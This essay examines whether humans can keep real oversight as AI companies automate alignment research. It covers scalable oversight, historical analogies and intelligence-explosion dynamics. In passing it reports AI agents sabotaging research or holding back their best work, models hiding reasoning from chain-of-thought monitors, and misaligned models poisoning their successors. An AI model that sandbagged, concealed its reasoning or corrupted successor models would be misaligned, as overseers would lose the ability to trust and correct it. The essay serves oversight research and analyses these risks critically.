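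Carlsmith is most hopeful about empirical research. People have a good record of judging physics and biology, he argues, because experiments keep contradicting wrong ideas. Much alignment research is also experimental, with the advantage that researchers can look inside a model and run tests at computer speed. So people should be able to judge this part well enough to automate it. The automated researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate the rest of alignment research.

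He expects the most trouble from "everything else", which he calls conceptual research. This is work that nobody can check by experiment or proof at the time they need to rely on it, such as a theory of how a future system might become dangerous, or the argument that ties many test results into a case for releasing a model. People can only think and argue about such work, and in philosophy and politics that has left them with lasting disagreements. He also thinks the plan could fail because AI systems sabotage the research or hold back their best work, or because companies don't give it enough time, staff and computing power. OpenAI's experience with its 20% promise makes the risk of too few resources easy to believe.

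Like Bowkis and colleagues, he regards the final safety assessment as a matter of judgment that no experiment settles. They differ mainly on how reassuring the history of science is. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light, and gave it up only after the experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Science corrected the error, but it had decades to do so, and nothing terrible happened in the meantime.

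Faster experiments resolve part of this objection. When one of the April methods failed on Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers found out easily and without harm to anyone. Such errors are easy to correct, and much of alignment research may consist of claims that can be tested this safely. But there is no equally safe way to test whether a model will behave well once it is powerful enough to get away with behaving badly. Carlsmith acknowledges that a company with a flawed safety case might not get to try again. His optimism is therefore better founded for most of the research than for the decision the research is meant to support.

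### Why testing leaves work for people

*Automation collapse*, a post from the Safety Cases team at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that testing what agents produce instead of judging their reasoning saves less human work than it seems to. A company might hope that if a model trained with an agent's method passes every safety test, perhaps nobody needs to understand the method.

A plan to automate alignment research "collapses" into a human one in the sense that people still have to write and defend a safety argument. If a company's people design an alignment method themselves and use AI only to fill in details, they should be able to explain why the method is safe before relying on it. If agents invent the method and people look only at test results, the people still need a reason to believe that the tests would catch an unsafe model. That reason has to cover the agents, the tools and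 data they can use, and the tests, all working together, which is a more complicated system than a method people designed themselves.

The August experiment fits this description well. The agents invented the methods, but Chen and colleagues had to argue that the agents couldn't see the hidden tests, that the geometric mean would stop them from neglecting one test, and that the monitor would catch forbidden shortcuts. The weak check on instruction-following was one gap in this argument, and more work by the agents would not have closed it.

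One reader commented on the post that the necessary argument might sometimes be trivial. That may be true for a narrow task, but it is unlikely for a whole research programme, because people may be consistently wrong about some questions in ways that an agent's work exploits, and a long series of steps can be unsafe even if every step looks fine.

People can avoid the collapse by checking the agents' reasoning as well as the test results. The short papers in the August experiment make this possible, though there are 1,601 of them to read. The post warns that such checking is hard and says companies should decide in advance who will do it and what evidence they will accept. It also suggests looking for a simpler plan with less automation, which might work with weaker models and be easier to keep secure.

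The post deliberately leaves out a more advanced possibility, in which people stop checking results because they trust AI systems to know when their own results are right. It explains what companies would need to do to be as confident in an automated method as in a human one, but it doesn't predict that they will do this assurance work. A company in a hurry could accept less confidence.

### Using AI to help people judge

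The main proposal for making this task manageable is scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they could not judge well alone. In the simplest version, one model critiques another's work and a person decides whether the criticisms are right. Another approach divides a hard question into smaller ones that people can answer. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge.

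The researcher with the overnight report could have used a debate between two models. One argues that the new training method reduces false answers, and the other replies that the script scored only 700 of the 1,000 answers. She can check this objection by counting the scored answers, even if she wouldn't have thought of it herself. This is much easier than searching the whole experiment for something wrong.

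The direct evidence that AI assistance helps human reviewers is encouraging but limited. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people who read a model's critiques found 50% more flaws in summaries. This held even when other people had deliberately written summaries that were plausible but wrong. The result doesn't show how many flaws reviewers still miss with help, and a summary is far easier to check than a research programme. OpenAI also warned that AI assistance could amplify any subtle biases in the assistant.

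The April experiment adds indirect evidence, since Anthropic treats weak-to-strong supervision as a stand-in for overseeing AI that is smarter than people. It hopes that a method that works across many fields could train agents to judge questions without clear answers, such as whether a research project is worth doing. But the researchers needed the correct answers to calculate how much of the gap a method recovered. If nobody knew the answers, they couldn't tell whether the strong model had overcome the weak model's mistakes or learned to repeat them convincingly.

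Debate and similar methods also have known weaknesses. A model may recognise that a long argument is wrong but be unable to point to a step that a person would see is wrong. Dividing a question into parts helps only if the parts are easier to judge. One part of a safety assessment might be how well the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a large one, and experts could disagree about that too. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing methods have no good way to combine the answers when they are correlated. In the example with ten papers, debates could reach the right verdict on every paper and still leave the company estimating the risk at 0.1% instead of 5.1%.

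Researchers can study some aspects of human oversight before anyone depends on it. Carlsmith suggests testing whether physicists who don't know string theory can use an AI system with that expertise to reproduce recent results that were not in its training data. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, while a second team looks for them with AI help. The share of errors the second team finds would directly measure whether people can review automated alignment research, as OpenAI's plan assumed they could. This measure might still overstate people's ability, because the first team can hide only the kinds of errors that it can come up with, even with the agent's help.

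## Whether the historical cases apply to AI research

People who expect researchers to keep control of automated research often reason from earlier fields. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. When experts in earlier fields automated their own work, they moved on to specifying the work and checking the results.
2. AI research resembles those fields in the ways that matter.
3. AI researchers will therefore also move on to specifying and checking, and will keep control of their research.

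The best-known argument of this kind is *AI as Normal Technology*, in which the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to take decades to transform the economy. They think people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this won't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They predict that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's work.

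In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) compares the change to the arrival of engines on boats. Rowers both moved and steered the boat, but once engines moved it, steering and navigation became specialised jobs. He expects AI researchers to build less and evaluate more. He also points out that programmers have adopted successive waves of better tools since machine code. He estimates that each wave made them nearly ten times as productive, yet the number of jobs has grown roughly 10,000-fold.

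Narayanan thinks the comparison with earlier technologies holds unless something like recursive self-improvement makes the future very different from the past. If that happens, it will happen in AI research first.

### Which fields people remember

The first premise fits programmers and chip designers well but some other experts badly. Hurricane forecasters still issue the official forecast, although in 2025 a machine predicted most storm tracks better than they did. Strong correspondence chess players now seem to add very little to their engines' play.

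People looking for precedents are also more likely to find fields that still exist, because those fields have members who tell their history. The human computers have no successors to do this, though they are an imperfect counterexample because outsiders proposed the machine that replaced them. Writing machine instructions by hand has also almost disappeared as a job, but programming counts as a field that survived, partly because the people who switched to FORTRAN were still called programmers. If they had been given a new title, the same events might look like a field that automated itself out of existence.

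Experts can also keep their jobs without keeping real oversight, as Cigna's doctors did when they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Narayanan notes that the number of radiologists has grown since Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that they would nearly disappear, and that employment of translators has stayed roughly stable although AI almost matched them years ago. These are good reasons to doubt predictions of mass unemployment, but they don't show whether the experts still catch the machine's errors.

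It is easier to defend a narrower premise, that experts kept real oversight where they could state what they wanted and independently check whether they had got it. The second premise then has to be that AI researchers are in the same position. At least five differences between AI and earlier tools make this doubtful.

### No specification to check against

A compiler has to follow the definition of a programming language, but no document defines what an AI model will do. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that AI is "grown more than designed". He describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. He compares studying a model's internal workings to neuroscience, because researchers can explain small mechanisms but not the behaviour of the whole system.

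An AI agent's results are also less repeatable than a compiler's. Narayanan points out that an agent with a 70% success rate might always succeed at the same 70 tasks out of 100, or it might have a 30% chance of failing at each one. A researcher can learn which tasks need checking in the first case, but has to check everything in the second. His group tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

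However, people already supervise things that have no specification, including each other. Nobody can write down exactly how a junior researcher will behave, so her supervisor relies on her record and checks some of her results. Forecasters treat AI weather models much the same way. But unlike forecasters, AI researchers often don't find out quickly when a model was wrong.

One partial substitute for a specification is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this text during training, so the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this method less and less. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down. They also increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and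 other AI systems, many of which the company has to supervise.

### A tool that may learn the next job too

FORTRAN automated the translation of programs into machine code, but people still decided what to program. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI may break this pattern. Earlier technologies automated narrow tasks, so people could move into more complex roles, but AI may be able to fill those roles as well. For example, AI systems can increasingly work out which calculation a problem requires, which people using calculators have to do themselves.

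In AI research, the more complex role includes choosing experiments and judging their results. Claude Opus 5.5 has already beaten human experts at choosing experiments in one test. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be like explaining jokes, which AI systems were bad at until they learned it.

Other evidence suggests that people still have something to contribute. Anthropic picked 127 moments when a researcher had made a strong choice of next step, and a Claude judge preferred the suggestions of Anthropic's models only about 20% of the time. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report by the developers of a new AI model, analyses 769 records of tasks that 56 people carried out while developing the model. Agents often proposed methods and made revisions, while people made most of the final decisions. The developers think people are still better at judging what is worth trying before any results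 are available. But people may have made the final decisions simply because they were in charge.

Narayanan replies that AI improves fastest at tasks where a machine can check the answer, and that evaluation often lacks such a check. Evaluation also involves deciding what AI systems should be like, which depends partly on what people want. Being better at research doesn't give a machine the right to make that decision. Similarly, a hospital's board can set the hospital's goals without knowing how to perform surgery.

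This is a good argument for human authority, but oversight also requires the ability to judge the work. A board that can't tell good surgeons from bad ones has to rely on somebody who can. If AI researchers keep the right to set goals but can no longer tell whether the research serves those goals, their oversight is nominal.

### A tool that helps to build its successor

Tools have helped build better tools before. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the example of better computer chips, which run better software for designing chips. They think AI may do a larger share of the work than earlier tools did. As AI takes over more of the research, each improvement speeds up a larger share of the work on the next one.

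The danger for oversight is that a model could pass on a hidden fault. Programmers have known of a similar problem since 1984, when Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that secretly added a back door to the program that checks passwords. It also added the same trick to any new compiler it compiled. Someone could read every line of the new compiler's source code and find nothing wrong.

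Programmers can expose this trick by rebuilding the compiler with an unrelated one and comparing the results. AI researchers can't use quite the same defence, because two separately trained models will differ in billions of numbers even if neither has a hidden fault. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a misaligned model could "poison" the development of its successors. Anthropic says the rare misbehaviour of today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build other models.

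People could protect the most important steps and leave most of the rest to agents. For example, a company could require a person to approve every change to a model's training data and to the rules for rewarding it, and could use another developer's model to look for faults. This approach is promising, but the person would have to understand the changes, and agents might still influence the next model through a step that nobody thought to protect.

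### Months instead of decades

Programmers had decades to learn when they could trust compilers, but at Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits to more than 80% in about sixteen months. Researchers also have to learn how each new model fails. If that takes six months and the company changes models every three months, they will always rely on experience with an older model.

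The pace could increase further if AI did all the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe this possibility with a quantity *r*, the returns to research effort. It compares how fast better AI adds to the research workforce with how fast improvements become harder to find.

- If *r* is less than 1, progress gradually slows down.
- If *r* equals 1, progress continues at the same rate.
- If *r* is greater than 1, progress accelerates.

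The cited central estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else held the research back, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. Someone who now has a year to study a year's worth of progress would then have about five weeks.

Other constraints may well hold AI research back. Chan, Winter and colleagues stress that the data are limited, and that shortages of computing power or tasks that are hard to automate could slow it down. The longest training runs already take three months or more. Such delays would give people time to catch up, and AI could also help them understand the work faster.

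Narayanan expects much slower change. He points out that factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electric motors, and thinks other organisations will need decades to adapt to AI. That may be true of the whole economy, but AI companies are the first to use their own tools, and they have already changed much faster. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the AI Futures Project's blog, argues that advanced AI will spread faster than they expect and that AI progress has no strict speed limits.

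### Competitors who check less

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to those that hand more decisions to AI. They also think companies will invest less in people's skills once they expect a machine to take over the work. An AI company might therefore stop training reviewers several years before AI could safely replace them.

Competition also affected earlier fields. It encouraged programmers to adopt FORTRAN early, but chip companies compete fiercely and still put great effort into verification, because they bear the consequences of their own mistakes. Competition discourages checking mainly when nobody notices the errors or somebody else bears the consequences, and both could be true of errors in AI research.

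Rules that apply to every company would remove much of the disadvantage of being careful. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thinks pausing alone would mainly change which company leads. Verification would be difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI also wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements based on what AI systems can do. A company may lobby for rules that suit it, so supporting rules that would delay its own models would be better evidence of its commitment.

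### Comparing the fields

These differences matter less in a field that has other ways to catch errors. The table compares earlier fields with AI research on four properties that make oversight easier. Its entries are rough judgments based on the cases above.

| Field | Cheap independent check | Stable tool | Fast feedback on errors | Outside body that enforces standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming with compilers | Yes, by running the program | Yes | Usually | For some uses, such as aircraft software |
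| Chip design | Yes for the gates, no for the whole design | Mostly | Within months, usually before the chip goes on sale | Rarely, though customers punish failures |
| Weather forecasting | Yes, by waiting for the weather | Less so since AI models arrived | Within days, but years for rare storms | In part, through government accuracy targets |
| Mathematics with proof checkers | Yes for proofs, no for whether the statement is the intended one | Yes for the checker, no for the AI that finds proofs | Yes for faulty proofs | Only journals and library reviewers |
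| AI research | For some tasks, such as speeding up code | No | Yes for test scores, slow or absent for wrong conclusions | Hardly at all for internal research |
| Alignment research | Rarely for the most important claims | No | Possibly too late to prevent harm | Hardly at all for internal research |

None of the earlier fields has all four properties, so experts can evidently keep oversight without some of them. Mathematicians need little outside enforcement because proof checkers are so good. Forecasters can work with changing models because they soon see their mistakes when they compare their forecasts with the actual weather.

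AI research has two of these protections for routine engineering, where a test can quickly show whether a program works. It has much weaker protection for conclusions about how a model will behave, and alignment research has almost no protection for its most important conclusions. The historical cases therefore give some reason to expect people to keep real oversight of agents that speed up code, but much less reason to expect it for agents that assess whether the next model is safe.

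Governments could add an outside oversight body without waiting for better science. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that independent auditors or supervisors could work inside some AI companies, and cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at reactors, as a model. They find that current reporting rules either cover companies' internal use of AI for research poorly or don't specify what to report. Inspectors could stop a company from skipping existing safety checks, though they couldn't make its safety claims easier to check.

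### Losing influence without an accident

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence gradually, even if no AI system rebels and nothing obviously fails. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. For example, a government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep those workers content. If AI does the work and generates the government's revenue, that reason becomes weaker. Making each AI system do what its designer intends would not be enough to prevent this.

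"Gradual Disempowerment" discusses economies, cultures and states, but says that similar arguments could apply to research. A company that can't build its next model without its researchers has to take their objections seriously, because they could refuse to work or quit. If AI agents can replace them, a resignation does the company much less harm. The researchers might keep their job titles and still approve every important experiment, while their objections had less and less effect on the company's decisions.

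This could happen to researchers who understand the work perfectly, so comprehension audits alone wouldn't prevent it. Legal protection for people who object might help, and an outside body that has to hear their objections might too.

The argument depends on AI continuing to improve while people fail to react. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A visible accident could interrupt the process, but OpenAI's two-week pause after the Hugging Face attack didn't reverse the longer trend towards handing research to agents.

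### Handing research over deliberately

Some people would accept an end to human checking given strong enough evidence that the AI systems were safe. OpenAI's original plan for alignment research was a step toward this, since people would have reviewed work by systems they had good reason to trust. Under a complete handover, those systems would decide when their own work was good enough.

The case for a handover is that human checking can make results worse. Suppose an AI system gets 95 out of 100 research decisions right. A reviewer overrules it ten times, correcting three mistakes and spoiling seven good decisions, so only 91 of the final decisions are right. Her review also takes time. If AI became much better than people at alignment research, slow and inaccurate reviews could delay the work that would make later systems safe.

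Her review could still be worthwhile if the three mistakes were much more serious than the seven she introduced. People would have to know how the mistakes compared before they stopped reviewing, and the evidence would come from safety research that they already find hard to judge. Once they stopped, they would probably also lose some of their ability to tell whether the handover had been a mistake.

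A company could reduce these risks by handing over one kind of work at a time. Before each handover, it could compare how well human and AI reviewers catch planted errors, and afterwards it could keep a trained team able to take the work back. Anthropic considers it possible that models will be aligned enough to solve problems that people haven't solved, and wise enough to halt development if they can't solve them. It also considers it possible that misalignment will grow until people lose control. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI admits it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

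### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

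Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then works more independently and eventually makes scientific discoveries. A professor predicted that once AI could run the whole research cycle, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try to remove people. A researcher at a leading company thought that human time would stop limiting progress once models could evaluate their own answers well enough. If they are right, checking will be the next job to be automated, and people won't keep it for long.

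In sixteen interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive progress, and academics were generally more sceptical than company researchers. Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, which is close to the role Narayanan expects people to keep.

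The numbers don't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and fewer than one in seven agreed to take part. Ten of them came through personal contacts or recommendations, including contacts from an AI safety training programme. Company researchers also know the newest models better and have a financial interest in believing those models will be powerful.

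Participants disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments if AI crossed them. One former company researcher called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Almost all participants favoured more transparency. Transparency would be especially useful if companies keep their best research models to themselves. Half of the 20 participants with a clear view on this expected them to.

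### Calls for lasting human control

Pachocki believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies agree on shared safety standards. He would then make those standards mandatory and have auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforce them.

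Pachocki's warning is more credible because it could lead to limits on his own company, OpenAI. But he also writes that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. This is the competitive pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it makes voluntary slowdowns hard to rely on. Pachocki wants people to remain involved as AI improves itself, but he doesn't say how much of the process they would have to understand.

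On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

Taken literally, "always" would rule out a complete handover even with excellent evidence that it was safe. But a country could still comply with only nominal oversight, by having somebody sign off on every new model. To prevent that, the agreement would have to specify what the person signing must be able to explain, how reviewers must show they can catch errors, and whose objection can stop the work.
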